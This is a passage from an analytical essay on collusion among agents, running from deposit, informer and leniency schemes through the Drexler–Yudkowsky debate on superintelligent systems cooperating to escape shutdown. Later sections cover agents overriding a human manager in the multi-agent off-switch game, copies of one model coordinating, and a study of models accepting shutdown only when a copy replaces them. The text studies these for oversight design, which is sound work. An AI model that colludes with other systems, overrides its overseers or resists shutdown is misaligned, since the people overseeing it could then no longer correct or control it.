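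Broadcasts help because a treacherous general can no longer give two soldiers different orders. Signatures help because one soldier can show the other the order the general signed, provided they agree on which signature is the general's.

Punishment works only while the agents still have something to lose. If everyone knows which round of conversation is the last, an agent can cheat in that round without fear of punishment. The protocols that rely on punishment therefore have no fixed limit on their length, though they finish quickly on average.

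Abraham and colleagues concede that their results shift trust to private lines that nobody can intercept or to whoever keeps the list of keys. The results can also help colluders, because even two self-interested agents can use cryptography to approximate a mediator who coordinates their moves. However, talking to each other can't replace a third party who holds their deposits.

### Paying one of two colluders to inform

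A principal may be able to break up a coalition by paying a member to betray it. The colouring protocol does this by rewarding the checker for exposing the solver, but the reward fails if the two can make a binding agreement to stay silent. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed contracts for this harder case in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*.

A client gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. Suppose it pays each company 10 for work that costs the company 6, and each leaves a deposit of 40. If the answers differ, an arbitrator repeats the work for 25. The company that cheated loses its deposit, of which 25 pays the arbitrator and the remaining 15 goes to the honest company as a bonus.

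Two honest companies earn 4 each. If they send the same wrong answer, they save the cost of the work and earn 10 each. But a company that knows its partner will cheat can do the work, collect the bonus and earn 19, so the agreement to cheat collapses. This requires the bonus to be larger than the cost of the work. If d is the deposit, a the arbitrator's fee and c the cost of the work, the condition is

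d − a > c.

The companies can respond with a side contract, enforced by a program on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls). One company, the leader, pays the other, the follower, a bribe of 2. Each also stakes 60, which it forfeits to its partner if it doesn't send the agreed wrong answer. A follower who betrays the leader ends up with 19 − 60 = −41. Each time the client offered a larger bonus, the companies could raise their stakes.

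Dong and colleagues escape this loop by letting the follower inform the client without breaking the side contract. The follower reports the plan to the client before signing. It then sends the agreed wrong answer to protect its stake, and secretly gives the client the right one. The client calls in the arbitrator, takes both companies' deposits, and pays the follower enough to cover its lost deposit plus a reward.

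| What the companies do | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Both cheat and nobody reports | 8 | 12 |
| Both cheat and the follower reports | −42 | 21 |

A leader who expects to lose 42 won't propose the plan, so both companies work honestly. If a leader did propose it, the client would get the right answer at a net cost of 10, because the confiscated deposits pay for most of the reward.

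Companies might also invent an offence to collect the reward. The informer therefore has to deposit the arbitrator's fee of 25, which it loses if nobody cheated. Two companies that staged a real offence would also lose money, ending up with −42 + 21 = −21 between them, compared with 8 for honest work.

The scheme appears to have a gap, however, because the companies could agree that the program will destroy both their stakes if the client calls in the arbitrator even though their answers match. The client would normally do that only after a report, so a follower who informed would lose about 40 instead of gaining 21. Dong and colleagues assume that money moves only among the parties to the contracts, which seems to rule out destroying it. A client could make such a clause riskier for the companies by occasionally calling the arbitrator at random, but it would have to pay for those checks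 when the answers were right.

### Bait for a larger coalition

One informer is enough to break up collusion between two companies, but in a larger group several members may have to defect, and some of the others may not respond to any reward. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) addresses this problem for the computers that maintain a blockchain. These computers have to agree on each new entry, and a coalition that gets two groups of them to accept conflicting entries can spend the same money twice. In 2020, attackers double-spent $5.6 million on the Ethereum Classic blockchain.

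Suppose there are ten participants, and each accepts an entry once seven support it. They can't wait for more, because three might never answer. Four of the ten collude, and network delays separate the six honest participants into two groups of three. The colluders tell the first group they support one entry and tell the second they support another. Each group counts seven supporters, so the two groups accept different entries. With only three colluders, at least one group would count fewer than seven. If one of the four defects and supports neither entry, each group counts only six and accepts nothing.

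TRAP requires a deposit from every participant and makes the first decision provisional. Participants sign their messages, so anyone who supports two conflicting entries leaves proof of the fraud. In a second stage, each participant sends an encrypted message containing either its provisional decision or a proof of fraud, and reveals the key only after the others have recorded the message. If any proofs appear, one participant who sent one in time receives a reward, chosen by lottery if there are several, and the other colluders lose their deposits. Because the messages stay secret until they are recorded, colluders cannot wait to see whether someone informs and then rush to claim the reward.

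Suppose two of the four colluders are self-interested, two are malicious, and splitting the record would bring in 600. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that malicious members let the others keep all the proceeds, so each self-interested member expects 300. With deposits of 110, a self-interested member who informed alone would collect 330 from the other three, so it prefers to inform.

In general, let G be the proceeds, L the deposit, R the reward, and m the number of defections needed to stop the split. The self-interested members inform if

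R/m − L(m − 1)/m > G/k.

The left-hand side is what an informer expects from the lottery when m members inform, and the right-hand side is its share of the proceeds. The reward also can't exceed the deposits that the other colluders lose, so a coalition of self-interested agents that staged a fraud to win the reward would break even at best. Malicious members might be willing to lose their deposits, but honest participants would not pay for the reward.

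TRAP works if

n > 3k/2 + 3t and n > 2(k + t).

With two self-interested and two malicious members, the first condition requires more than nine participants and the second more than eight, so ten are enough. Without bait, the group would need more than 3(k + t) participants, or at least thirteen. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that no protocol without bait can guarantee agreement with fewer if messages may take an unknown time to arrive. They leave open whether a better protocol could work with fewer participants than TRAP needs.

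Bait is necessary even when the faulty agents merely stop working. Nine participants can normally reach agreement even if up to four crash. But if one of the others profits from disagreement, no protocol can guarantee agreement without bait, according to *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021).

### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities encourage cartel members to betray each other. Under a leniency programme, the first member to come forward with evidence usually gets full immunity, and later ones may get reduced penalties. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a European cartel of truck manufacturers, which the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, one of the members, had revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

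Immunity only cancels a penalty, so it is worth nothing to a firm that expects no penalty. Suppose a firm would earn another 30 million from the cartel if it stayed secret, but would lose that profit and pay a fine of 100 million if someone exposed it. If the chance of exposure is p, staying silent is worth

30(1 − p) − 100p = 30 − 130p.

Confessing first is worth 0, because the firm avoids the fine but loses the profit. So the firm should confess if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 23%. Part of that chance is that another member will confess, and the other members are making the same calculation, so suspicion can start a race to confess. But if investigators rarely find cartels and the firms trust one another, the firms can all stay silent. Leniency therefore depends on the authority being able to catch some cartels without a confession.

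Leniency works only if the firm fears the fine, but a whistleblower reward can work even when the firm stays loyal to its partners, because it pays an individual employee, who may have little to gain from the cartel. Idowu and colleagues cite research on American schemes suggesting that paying informants a share of the fines can bring in many more good tips. The employee also has to value the reward more than the job they may lose by reporting, so the European Union requires its member states to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

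### Agents with no reason to inform

These rewards all depend on someone gaining personally by informing. If one company secretly owned both of Dong and colleagues' clouds, it would earn 8 if both worked honestly, 20 if they sent the same wrong answer, and −21 if one cheated and reported the other. Both clouds would therefore cheat, and neither would report the other. If the client raised the reward until reporting earned the company more than 20, the company would stage the offence to collect it, just as the contractor and inspector would if the bonus for finding faults were too high.

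An adversary sends the wrong answer whatever the client offers, and Dong and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that cloud companies are more likely to cut corners for profit than to attack a client for no reason, and suggest cryptographic proofs for clients who can't assume this. At the time, such proofs typically cost between a thousand and a billion times as much as the computation, while each of Dong and colleagues' contracts cost less than a dollar to run.

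A principal who uses bait also has to judge correctly how many members would take it. In the TRAP example, suppose that three of the four colluders are malicious instead of two. The one self-interested member could now keep the whole 600, so the reward of 330 no longer tempts it and the split goes ahead. Larger deposits could pay for a larger reward, but ten participants would still be too few for TRAP's guarantee, which now requires at least 11. Even a reward that is large enough under the model doesn't help if the malicious members add their own money to the bribe, because the model assumes that colluders have only the proceeds to share.

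### Applying human measures to AI agents

Idowu and colleagues consider how five kinds of measures against human collusion might apply to AI agents: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance. Most of their ideas are proposals, but some of the measures have simple counterparts. An agency that rotates its inspectors could also rotate AI models or change which ones work together. A buyer who uses sealed bids to stop suppliers from watching one another could have AI agents act without seeing one another's moves.

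Penalties can also work on agents that learn from rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Collusion fell sharply when the experimenters penalised any program that charged more than the market average, and it almost disappeared when the penalties were large.

They also describe a leniency rule for pricing programs. A regulator guarantees the revenue of the first program to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the programs respond to the guarantee as intended, they race to cut prices and the regulator never has to pay.

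Sanctions and leniency are harder to apply to AI agents that don't have a stable identity. A fined company usually still exists the following year, whereas a developer can change an agent slightly and redeploy it as a new one with a clean record. Deposits help because the principal already holds the money when the offence occurs.

Reports from AI agents may also be difficult to verify. A human whistleblower can hand over emails, but an AI agent may have only its own summary of what happened, and a dishonest agent could falsely accuse its competitors. The contracts for cloud computing avoid this problem because an arbitrator can repeat the calculation, and TRAP avoids it because conflicting signatures prove the fraud. Rewards for informing are therefore most promising for tasks where cheating leaves evidence that others can check. They can't help if an agent has learned a collusive habit in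 training and doesn't recognise it as collusion.

Even agents that can report honestly may exploit the scheme or avoid using it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the benefits of immunity. TRAP's rule against staged offences suggests a remedy, paying informers no more than their partners lose. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly may also exclude an informer from later deals. Changing agents' partners or hiding their identities would make this harder. But restricting communication to prevent collusion can also stop agents from reporting it.

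It is also unclear who would want the money. A reward changes a learning agent's behaviour because training adjusts the agent to earn more of it. A language model that has finished training may not respond to a promised payment as a learning agent would. Its owner would normally pay any deposit, and so has a reason to supervise it, but may know nothing about the collusion. If all the agents have the same owner, a reward that one earns from another's deposit leaves the owner no better off.

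## Would very capable AI systems cooperate against the people using them?

Principals who rely on contracts, bounties or isolation have to foresee the deals their agents might make. AI systems much more capable than people might find deals that nobody foresaw. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people could still have such systems check one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the systems would cooperate against the people using them.

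### Drexler's conditions

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers AI systems that answer questions better than any person but might lie. Drexler would still use them, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. He answers the usual objection, that the systems would all collude, by arguing that collusion is fragile and that designers can choose conditions that disrupt it. He repeated the argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists the conditions in pairs and explains why designers might want the safer ones anyway.

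| Easier to collude | Harder to collude | Other reason to choose the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | More proposals to choose from |
| The plan survives defections | One defector ruins the plan | Any one of several critics can catch a bad answer |
| Similar agents | Agents with different histories and opposed aims | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies between parts |
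| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | A fixed model with no memory gives stable results |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge | Training for a task needs only information about that task |

The first three conditions work together. Suppose a plot needs all 20 systems, and each would join with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is about 12%. If they are so alike that one argument persuades either all of them or none, the chance is 90%. Using many systems therefore protects the principal only if the systems differ.

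Having more agents protects the user only if a single defector can stop the collusion. A commenter on the 2022 version objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier to gather enough people for a coup. Suppose a coup needs five members, and each member is independently willing with probability 0.1. The chance of finding five willing members is 1 in 100,000 in a circle of five, but about 4% in a circle of 20.

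The other conditions remove ways to coordinate. Narrow channels stop agents from sharing what they learn during the task, and if agents make only a single decision, there is no later round to punish an agent that defects. An agent that knows little about its situation can't tell who else is involved or what they would do. Drexler also suggests denying the systems a shared clock, so they can't synchronize their actions, and rerunning a system from a saved state to see how it behaves under different circumstances.

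Drexler argues against the claim that collusion is inevitable, so he needs only one workable design. In an exchange collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Adam Jermyn objected that this standard is unhelpful because people have to choose between approaches based on how likely each is to succeed. Jermyn also doubted that anyone could constrain communication between models deployed over the internet, and noted that language models learn from much the same text. Drexler replied that these problems affect some designs and some of his conditions, but not all of them. His reply addresses whether collusion is inevitable, but a developer still needs to know whether a particular system meets enough of the conditions.

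### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky asked Drexler to imagine 20 systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. Yudkowsky thought it arrogant to expect that people could get the systems to betray one another anyway. Each system could simulate a range of others it might be facing, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

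On this view, systems with different goals could still cooperate as long as they had something to gain from it and could predict one another. People would be left out because they couldn't predict the systems well enough to join the deal. Yudkowsky added that if people could predict them that well, they could negotiate with a single system and wouldn't need several.

Drexler anticipated part of this argument. He argued that even if nearly isolated systems could work out that others like them existed, they should also work out that there were critics with different knowledge and opposed aims, and so recognise that plotting was risky.

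Yudkowsky conceded that some possible set of 20 systems would include a defector, and that weaker systems might fail to cooperate. But he doubted that weaker systems could protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, which people could use to build defences first. Yudkowsky also disliked the idea of training systems to catch each other's lies, because this teaches them to think about deception. He thought it safer, though still very dangerous, to build one system that does a narrow engineering task and never thinks about minds.

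### Are the systems playing a constant-sum game?

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players, one can gain only at the other's expense. Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought that current training methods couldn't reliably produce such goals. One commenter replied that ambitious systems would be opposed anyway, because each would want to control the universe and only one could. Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, compared two sets of payoffs:

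| Outcome | Payoffs if goals are exactly opposed | Payoffs if each cares only about its own control |
|---|---|---|
| First system takes control | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Second system takes control | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| People shut down both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two systems can cooperate to escape shutdown and then toss a coin for control. If their goals are exactly opposed, each expects 0 from the coin toss, the same as from being shut down, so neither has a reason to cooperate. If each cares only about its own control, it expects 1/2 from the coin toss and 0 from shutdown, so both prefer to cooperate even though they are rivals for control.

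The first commenter objected that "neither" would not last, because someone would eventually win. People should therefore count as a third player, and a system might ally with them as readily as with another system.

But making the total constant among three players doesn't prevent collusion. If each has a 1/3 chance of winning, any two can each raise their chance to 1/2 by defeating the third and tossing a coin to decide the winner. As in the partner-choosing game, the payoffs don't determine which pair will form. If, as Yudkowsky claims, the systems can predict one another better than people can predict them, an alliance against people is more likely. The first commenter expected at least some of the systems to share human aims, which would make an alliance with people more likely.

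### Christiano's request for assumptions

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked for an explicit argument that collusion would be hard to prevent. In his example, two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1, but if the other agent interferes, that agent earns 1 and the thief loses 2.

If both agents steal and neither interferes, each earns 1 a day. An agent who steals and also stops the other earns 2, which gives each a reason to interfere, but they can still cooperate by promising not to. If the designer prevents binding promises, they can retaliate the next day against anyone who interferes. If they meet only once, they may read each other's reasoning or use whatever they observe about each other as a signal. Even without any contact, they might cooperate by simulating each other. To prevent cooperation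 by blocking these routes one at a time, a designer has to find them all.

Christiano nevertheless doubted that ordinary training would produce agents who looked for such routes. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, makes small changes that would have improved a system's score on the inputs it received. Let bᵢ be the input in round i, fᵢ the system's rule for responding to it, and ℓ the penalty for a bad response. In simple cases where every small improvement leads towards the best rule, training guarantees that, for any fixed alternative rule f′,

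Σ ℓ(fᵢ(bᵢ), bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(bᵢ), bᵢ) + an error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Training compares the two rules on the same inputs. If the input shows another agent committing a theft, a rule that stops it scores better than one that allows it. The lenient rule gets no credit for any favour the other agent might do in return, so training favours interference.

Christiano acknowledged that the guarantee doesn't cover the more complicated problems that neural networks solve, and that training might produce an agent that pursues its own goals and colludes to achieve them. He also agreed that designers shouldn't count on conflict between agents with long-term goals. The guarantee offers even less protection if training rewards an agent for the result of a long task, because doing a favour early in the task can then earn a reward later.

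### Incentives and abilities

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the systems have an incentive to collude, because they care about something beyond their current task and can get more of it by cooperating with each other than by helping people. They must also be able to recognise potential partners, predict what those partners will do and carry out a plan before people can stop it.

Drexler's argument works only if at least one system would rather expose a plot than join it, or has no stake in the plot. People must also be able to keep the systems different from one another, restrict their communication and recognise a valid warning.

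Yudkowsky's prediction would look less likely if capable systems with long-term goals kept exposing one another even when they knew they could gain by colluding, or if different kinds of systems remained bad at predicting one another as they became more capable. Drexler's case would be weaker if varied systems with narrow communication channels repeatedly settled on the same plot, or if critics trained to find faults stayed silent. We can learn little about Yudkowsky's prediction from a successful test with weak systems, or about Drexler's design from collusion between two similar systems.

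Another commenter takes the intermediate view that Drexler is right about large, carefully designed groups and Yudkowsky is right about unconstrained pairs. An example of such a pair is two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a debate before a human judge. Each has only one partner to predict, and there is no third system to expose them. Only one can win, but Christiano notes that both may gain by changing the set-up, for example if they can take control of the scoring. The intermediate view seems the most plausible of the three, provided that the members of the large group are different from one another, since twenty copies of one model may be no safer than a pair.

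### When cooperation helps the principals

Preventing cooperation can also do harm. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study settings where several principals each have one agent. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets a payoff of 6 if it takes the motorway alone and 3 if both take it. It gets 2 if it takes the beach road alone and 0 if both take it.

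Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they can agree to toss a coin for the motorway and send the loser along the beach, they average 4 each. When the cars' goals match their passengers' goals, the passengers benefit from this agreement.

Now suppose the beach road is flooded and a passenger sent along it gets −4, but the cars don't take floods into account. If the cars cooperate, the passengers average (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If the cars act selfishly, both take the motorway and the passengers get 3 each, so the passengers are better off when the cars don't cooperate.

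Sourbut and colleagues prove a general limit on how much the principals can lose, compared with the best average payoff available to them:

loss ≤ M + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)] + R.

Here, M measures how far the agents' goals differ from their principals', and C measures how well the agents cooperate, from 0 to 1. The agents' best possible average payoff is w*. Their average in the worst Nash equilibrium is w₀, or wₑ if they make mistakes. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and R allows for agents who give some principals' interests more weight than others'.

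Without the flood, M and R are 0, r is 1, and the cars make no mistakes. The limit is therefore (1 − C)(4 − 3), which falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation improves. With the flood, M is positive, and better cooperation does not reduce it. In the extreme case, every agent wants the exact opposite of what its principal wants, and equally strongly, so any gain in the agents' total payoff is a loss to the principals.

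Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games and found that principals did better, on average, as the agents cooperated more. Their plotted example sets the other measures at 0.9 out of 1, so the agents wanted nearly the same things as their principals. But good control of each agent isn't enough to ensure a good outcome. They prove that even when agents perfectly share their own principals' goals, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad as possible for the principals.

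### Agents who accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a reason an agent might do so willingly. Suppose an agent thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person it works for. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits, and the person can tell whether the plan is bad and stops it if so, the average is 5.

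People make mistakes, though, so waiting isn't always best. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when it is, for an agent whose estimate of a plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how error-prone the person is, the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, the AI waits if its average estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts without permission if the estimate is higher, and switches itself off if it is lower.

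Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents who each control an advertising campaign and share a human manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off. With both switched on, their expected payoffs are:

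| | Second launches | Second waits |
|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching no matter what the second does, and given that the first will launch, the second does better by launching too. Each worries that if it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign. Both override the manager without agreeing to do so, even though both want what is best for the firm and disagree only about what that is.

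If the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, one agent's decision doesn't affect the other's, because it adds the same amount to each of the other's options. But a small departure from that sum can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent launches its campaign only if it expects the campaign to be worth more than 0.5. It expects 0.4 if it launches alone, and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent launches, the first agent's campaign is worth 0.55, so it launches too.

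In the advertising example, both agents would expect to gain if they could bind themselves to wait. A promise alone wouldn't be enough, because the first agent would still prefer to launch. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe a crisis in which two countries' AI systems can act immediately or wait for human approval. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both acting and both waiting are equilibria, and a promise to wait would be self-enforcing. Isolating the two systems to prevent collusion would also prevent them from making that promise.

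## Should copies of one AI model be treated as one agent?

Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about groups of systems that might have different makers and different aims. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Copies can also share dispositions, information and objectives, but sharing one of these doesn't guarantee sharing the others, so identical weights alone are not enough reason to count the copies as one agent.

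Copies of one model always share dispositions, so they respond to the same input in the same way, apart from any randomness in word choice. They may have different information, because each has access only to its own instructions, files and messages. Whether they share an objective depends on what the objective refers to.

### Shared and self-directed goals

Two copies of a model can have identically worded goals but aim for different outcomes. If the goal is "my run scores well", "my" refers to a different run for each copy, just as two chess players who both think "I want to win" are opponents. A goal such as "this house is soundly wired" describes the same outcome for both copies.

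Suppose one copy is the contractor in the wiring example, another is the inspector, and the payments are the scores for their runs. The contractor has done shoddy work, and the inspector has seen it.

| What each copy wants | What the inspector does | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for its own run, with no deals possible | Reports the fault, for 15 instead of 10 | Independent agents |
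| A high score for its own run, with binding deals possible | Passes the work if the contractor gives it more than 5 | Self-interested agents who can make agreements |
| A high total score for all runs of the model | Passes the work, for a total of 90 instead of −5 | Team |
| A badly wired house | Passes the work, whatever the scores | Coordinated adversary |

If both copies aim to have the house soundly wired, they work as a team for the client. But if training has given the model the wrong goal, every copy shares it, and none has a reason to report the others.

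Whether copies act as one agent also depends on how the client scores their work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses models that seek reward only for the current episode, which it defines as a set of actions that share a reward. An episode can include work from several conversations. Copies of such a model would therefore work toward the same reward if the client gives the contractor and inspector a single score for the finished job, but not if the client scores them separately.

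Training might give a model self-directed goals or a goal that all its copies share. In an online comment, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke finds it plausible that training agents against one another makes their goals self-directed. But a model that learns to hand parts of a task to copies of itself has an incentive to identify with them, which might produce a shared goal. Meinke expects that developers currently do much more of this second kind of training.

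A goal that a model holds for itself could also become a shared goal if the model regards its copies as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the running process. The statements expressed no preferences. Before training, the models judged an identical deployment to be themselves less than 1% of the time. This rose to 70% for models that learned to identify with their weights, and was 0% for those that learned to identify with the running process.

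The models that identified with their weights also approved a plan to shut them down 74% of the time if an identical deployment would take over, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. Such a model might interpret the goal "I score well" as "any run of these weights scores well", a goal every copy would share. Hao and Ho asked about hypothetical situations and did not test whether copies would collude, so this shared goal is a conjecture.

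### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Copies with self-directed goals might still cooperate without contact. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to model collusion. Two agents can cooperate by keeping quiet about each other's misconduct, though each is tempted to report the other.

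In the twin version, the two players are duplicates who decide separately. Suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, it expects

- q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from cooperating, and
- 2(1 − q) = 2 − 2q from defecting.

Cooperating is better when q is above 3/4. If q is 0.9, for example, the agent expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting.

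A causal reasoner, which considers only what its choice causes, will always defect, even if it is certain that its twin will too. It can't affect its twin's choice, and defecting earns it 1 more whatever the twin does. Two causal reasoners therefore get 0 each, while two evidential reasoners that are sufficiently alike get 1 each.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that this disagreement is the same as an older one. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a visible $1,000, and also receives $1 million if a predictor has forecast that they would leave the $1,000 behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner plays the part of the predictor. Let r be what an agent gains by defecting, divided by what it gains when the other cooperates. Lewis calculated that the two ways of reasoning conflict when the other's reliability as a predictor is above

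(1 + r)/2.

Here r is 1/2, which gives 3/4 again. With Lewis's sums of money, the threshold is only 0.5005, so even a poor replica would be accurate enough. Lewis would defect even against a perfect replica, because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million. Leslie (1991) replied that a person with an exact double can "quasi-cause" what the double does. This isn't true causation, but Leslie considers it just as good for making sure that something happens.

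The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) used the term "superrationality" for the case for cooperating. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, if reasoning leads one person to cooperate, "it will guide everyone to say C", because rational thinking is the same for everyone. That is a bold assumption about people. The argument requires a much weaker assumption about copies of a model, because they will reach the same answer even if their reasoning is bad, as long as it is flawed in the same way.

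Language models also differ in how they respond to the dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and had fully switched to cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player.

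Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. On that assumption, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 2q − 1, so cooperating is better when q is above 1/2, rather than 3/4. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls, only two recognised that it was meaningless.

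The twin argument is weaker when copies have different jobs. Suppose a copy chooses a rule before it knows whether it will be the contractor or the inspector. Honest work and honest reports give it an average score of 25, while shoddy work with a clean report gives it 45, so it would choose the fraud. But once it is the inspector and has seen the shoddy work, its report is no longer evidence about what the contractor did. The inspector scores 15 for reporting the shoddy work and 10 for filing a clean report, so it will file a clean report only if it sticks to the rule it would have chosen beforehand or cares about the contractor's score.

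### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other can cooperate without any unusual theory of rational choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each program can read the other's text. Both programmers submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

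The two programs match, so each programmer gets 1. A programmer who submits anything else faces a program that defects and gets at most 0, so neither gains by being the only one to switch. A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because changing one program changes what the other does. Tennenholtz shows that programs like these can support any outcome of a game, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

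The programs have to be readable and have to be the ones that actually run. Tennenholtz's version also requires them to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code would make the other program defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

A sturdier version is a program that cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two such programs will both find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each is looking for a proof about the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates how the other would act against it and copies that action. With a small probability it cooperates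 without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically, so a stray comment in an opponent's code makes no difference.

Two copies of a language model have less information about each other than these programs do. Even if each can recognise that the other has the same weights, it may not have access to the other's instructions. Duclaux and colleagues study agents with only partial information about each other's programs. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the ordinary game, where players can't read each other's programs.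 In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect.

This gives the client a reason to keep each copy's instructions private. If a contractor copy knows that the inspector has the same weights, but doesn't know whether the client told the inspector to report every fault, the shared weights are poor evidence that the inspector will stay silent. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. However, the theorem concerns players with separate interests, so the client can't rely on it against a team with shared interests.

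### Cooperation based on similarity

Agents may need only one number about each other. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two parties each choose a threshold for their agent. The agents then see a noisy measure of how different they are, and each cooperates if the measure is at or below its threshold. For thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, agent i sees

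dᵢ = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where the noise Zᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, the agents always cooperate. Suppose one party lowers its threshold to 3/4 to make its agent defect more often. The difference is now 1/4 plus noise, so its agent cooperates half the time and the other agent cooperates three-quarters of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. On average, the party therefore gains 1/2 from its own agent's defections and loses 1/2 from the other agent's, so it is no better off. If cooperating raised the other's payoff by 3, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the party would gain 1/2 and lose 3/4.

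The measure has to be credible and sensitive to even small changes in how an agent decides. Otherwise, a party could make its agent less cooperative without the other agent detecting it. Even a good measure doesn't guarantee cooperation, because there is also an equilibrium in which both parties choose thresholds at which their agents never cooperate.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that ordinary training led to that uncooperative result in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where two neural networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the networks ended up at or close to mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation.

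A developer could therefore create this kind of cooperation by accident if training often rewards a model for working well with its own copies. The theory assumes that two parties choose their agents separately, so it applies less directly to one developer's copies than to agents from separate companies. Copies get their dispositions from a single training process, so they would be alike even if nobody found it profitable to make them so.

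### Focal points

Even agents who want to cooperate have to settle on one of several ways to do it. People often do this by picking a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, such as the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. Copies have an advantage because whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to the others.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to answer open-ended questions, such as naming a city. Some had a reason to match a partner's answer, some had a reason to differ, and some only had to give a valid answer. Each model's partner was a separate copy of itself. When they had a reason to match, copies gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When they had a reason to differ, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

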